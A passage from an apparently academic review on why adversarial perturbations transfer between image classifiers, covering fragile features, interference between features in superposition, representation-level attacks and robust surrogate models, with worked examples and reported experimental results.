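They did find one independent difference. When they cropped, flipped, rotated or recoloured images attacked by ordinary PGD at 16/255, the network still gave the chosen label 95.1% of the time. With non-transferring perturbations, it gave that label only 3.9% of the time and usually went back to the correct one. This may partly explain why attacks that average gradients over transformed copies transfer better, because averaging discards perturbations that work only on one exact arrangement of pixels.

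Another result from Crawford's group shows that fragile features depend on more than the training data. Ilyas and colleagues had tried to remove these features by rebuilding each training image from the late activations of an adversarially trained network. When Crawford's group repeated this, an ordinary network trained on the rebuilt images was 42.2% accurate under attack at 3/255, compared with 3.7% after training on the originals. At 8/255 its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network was still 61.6% accurate. The group found that the new network had still learned fragile features, although its training images came from a network that relied on them much less.

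### Features that interfere with one another

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, locate the fragility in how a network stores its features. Here a feature is a direction v in the space of a layer's activations. If feature i is present with strength aᵢ, the activations are

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

A layer with two activations has room for only two directions at right angles. Networks often need to store more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Some directions must then overlap. If all directions have length 1, reading feature j from the layer gives

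vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It does little harm when few features are present at once, as in most natural images, but an attacker can combine features in ways that don't occur in natural images.

Take three features in two dimensions. Features 1 and 2 are the evidence for two classes, and the correct label is whichever is stronger. Feature 3 is an unrelated pattern that the network also has to store:

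v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), v₃ = (0.71, −0.71)

An image with feature strengths (0.5, 0.8, 0) gets scores of 0.5 for class 1 and 0.8 for class 2, so the network correctly predicts class 2. If an attacker raises feature 3 to 0.3, the scores become 0.71 and 0.59, and the network predicts class 1, even though features 1 and 2, which should decide the label, haven't changed. Each unit of change in feature 3 shifts the difference between the scores by 1.41, more than the same change in either of the other features.

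Whether this transfers depends on where another network puts feature 3. If it uses (0.71, 0.71), the same change raises both scores by 0.21 and class 2 keeps its lead. If it rotates all three directions together, every overlap stays the same and the attack works exactly as before. So two networks can share a weakness even if their individual activations look nothing alike. (Stevinson and colleagues use the same two positions for v₃, but treat feature 3 as a class of its own.)

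### Controlled networks and real classifiers

Stevinson's group tested this on small networks that pass evidence for several classes through a narrow layer. They could recompute the correct label after every attack, so they knew a changed answer was an error. PGD found perturbations close to those predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

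How often attacks transferred depended on the training data. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When neighbouring classes in a fixed cycle tended to appear together, the networks learned almost the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred. Similar data can therefore produce similar interference, at least in networks this simple.

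For real images, the group trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the class scores. They used the overlaps between the class directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the new label. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Networks trained from different random weights had similar overlaps. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had much the same effect as a narrow layer because it made the network use fewer dimensions.

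These results show that interference shapes attacks on real classifiers, but not that it makes the classifiers vulnerable. Widening the last layer from two dimensions to ten removed most of its interference, yet accuracy under attack at 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that limited capacity doesn't cause the weakness. The figures are also evidence that interference in the last layer isn't the main cause. Earlier layers may contain plenty of interference, which the experiment didn't control.

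The transfer rates of 5% to 98% come only from the small networks, and one result on real images suggests they may not apply more widely. When the group started from a transformer already trained on millions of photographs, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, and the order of the class directions varied at random between runs. If very accurate classifiers don't share an arrangement in their last layer, that layer can't be why attacks transfer between them.

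### Changing activations instead of pixels

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues reported in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (October 2025) that attacks on the input can transfer between models, while attacks on a network's internal representation generally don't. Representation attacks add a perturbation directly to a layer's activations.

Suppose networks A and B give the same output for every image, but A computes the score for a wrong class from its first activation and B computes it from its second. Adding 1 to the first activation raises the score in A and has no effect in B. But a change to the pixels that raises the score in A must also raise it in B, since the two networks compute the same function.

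In general, let the original network compute w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of activations. The twin has activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Adding d to the activations changes the two scores by

w · d in the original, and w · Qd in the twin

If Q is a random rotation and d is the best perturbation for the original network, the ratio of the two changes averages zero. For a layer with 512 activations, the ratio's typical size is about 0.035, and d is as likely to help the correct class as to harm it in the rotated network.

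Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, identical except for their random seeds. Using up to seven of the networks as surrogates, they looked for a single perturbation that would make networks assign 20 images of one class to another class. Perturbations of the pixels worked almost as well on new networks as on the surrogates. Perturbations of the activations worked on the surrogates but transferred far less at every layer tested. They had occasional partial success at the earliest layer, but adding surrogates or enlarging the perturbation didn't help.

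This failure is nearly inevitable, because separately trained networks don't number their channels in the same way. The comparison also favors pixel attacks, because if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit, 0.25, was about four times the 16/255 of the 2026 benchmark. In the group's tests on language models, perturbations of the representation did transfer between versions fine-tuned from the same model, whose activations remained closely aligned.

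None of this conflicts with the success of feature-level attacks. Those attacks change only the pixels, and the target model computes its own activations from the finished image. If such an image shifts the original network's activations by d, it shifts the twin's by Q⁻¹d, and the twin's score changes by

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹d) = w · d

which is exactly the change in the original. Real networks aren't exact twins, so the change may be smaller or absent, but the attacker never has to line up one network's channels with another's.

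### Where the predictions differ

If adversarial training stops a network from relying on fragile features, a perturbation made on that network has to alter sturdier ones, which other robust networks also use. Awad and colleagues explain the strong transfer between their robust models this way. Springer's group gave a similar explanation for the poor results of very robust surrogates against ordinary targets.

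It is less obvious why a slightly robust surrogate works so well. Perhaps mild adversarial training removes a network's own bugs before it removes the fragile features that other networks share. Sharpness-aware training seems to do something similar. In Crawford's tests it removed many of the bugs, but changing the shared features still took a perturbation of about three brightness levels on average, the same as in an ordinary network. After adversarial training it took 13. Bugs were already rare at 8/255, though, so removing them can't explain much of the gain at 16/255 unless ImageNet networks have far more of them. No firm prediction about robust surrogates follows from the interference account, because Stevinson and colleagues leave open how adversarial training rearranges the features.

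The accounts differ more clearly on FIA, which is based on the assumption that models share the features of the object itself. In Ilyas's account, models share whatever predicts the label, which may look like noise to a person. FIA's masks don't separate such patterns from the object's recognizable features, because a faint texture spread over a whole animal survives the loss of scattered pixels just as its outline does. If interference is the cause, the best perturbation may be unrelated to the object, like feature 3 in the example, and an attack confined to the object would miss it.

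Training on wrong labels could help show whether perturbations transfer because they contain useful features or because models share the same interference. A network trained on transferable perturbations should do well on ordinary images if they contain useful features, but should learn very little if they rely on shared interference, since feature 3 is not evidence for class 1 in a natural image. The results so far favour useful features, because networks learned nothing useful from the perturbations that failed to transfer. But Nakkiran and Crawford's group compared ordinary PGD with perturbations designed not to transfer, and neither searched for perturbations that transfer but from which a network learns nothing useful.
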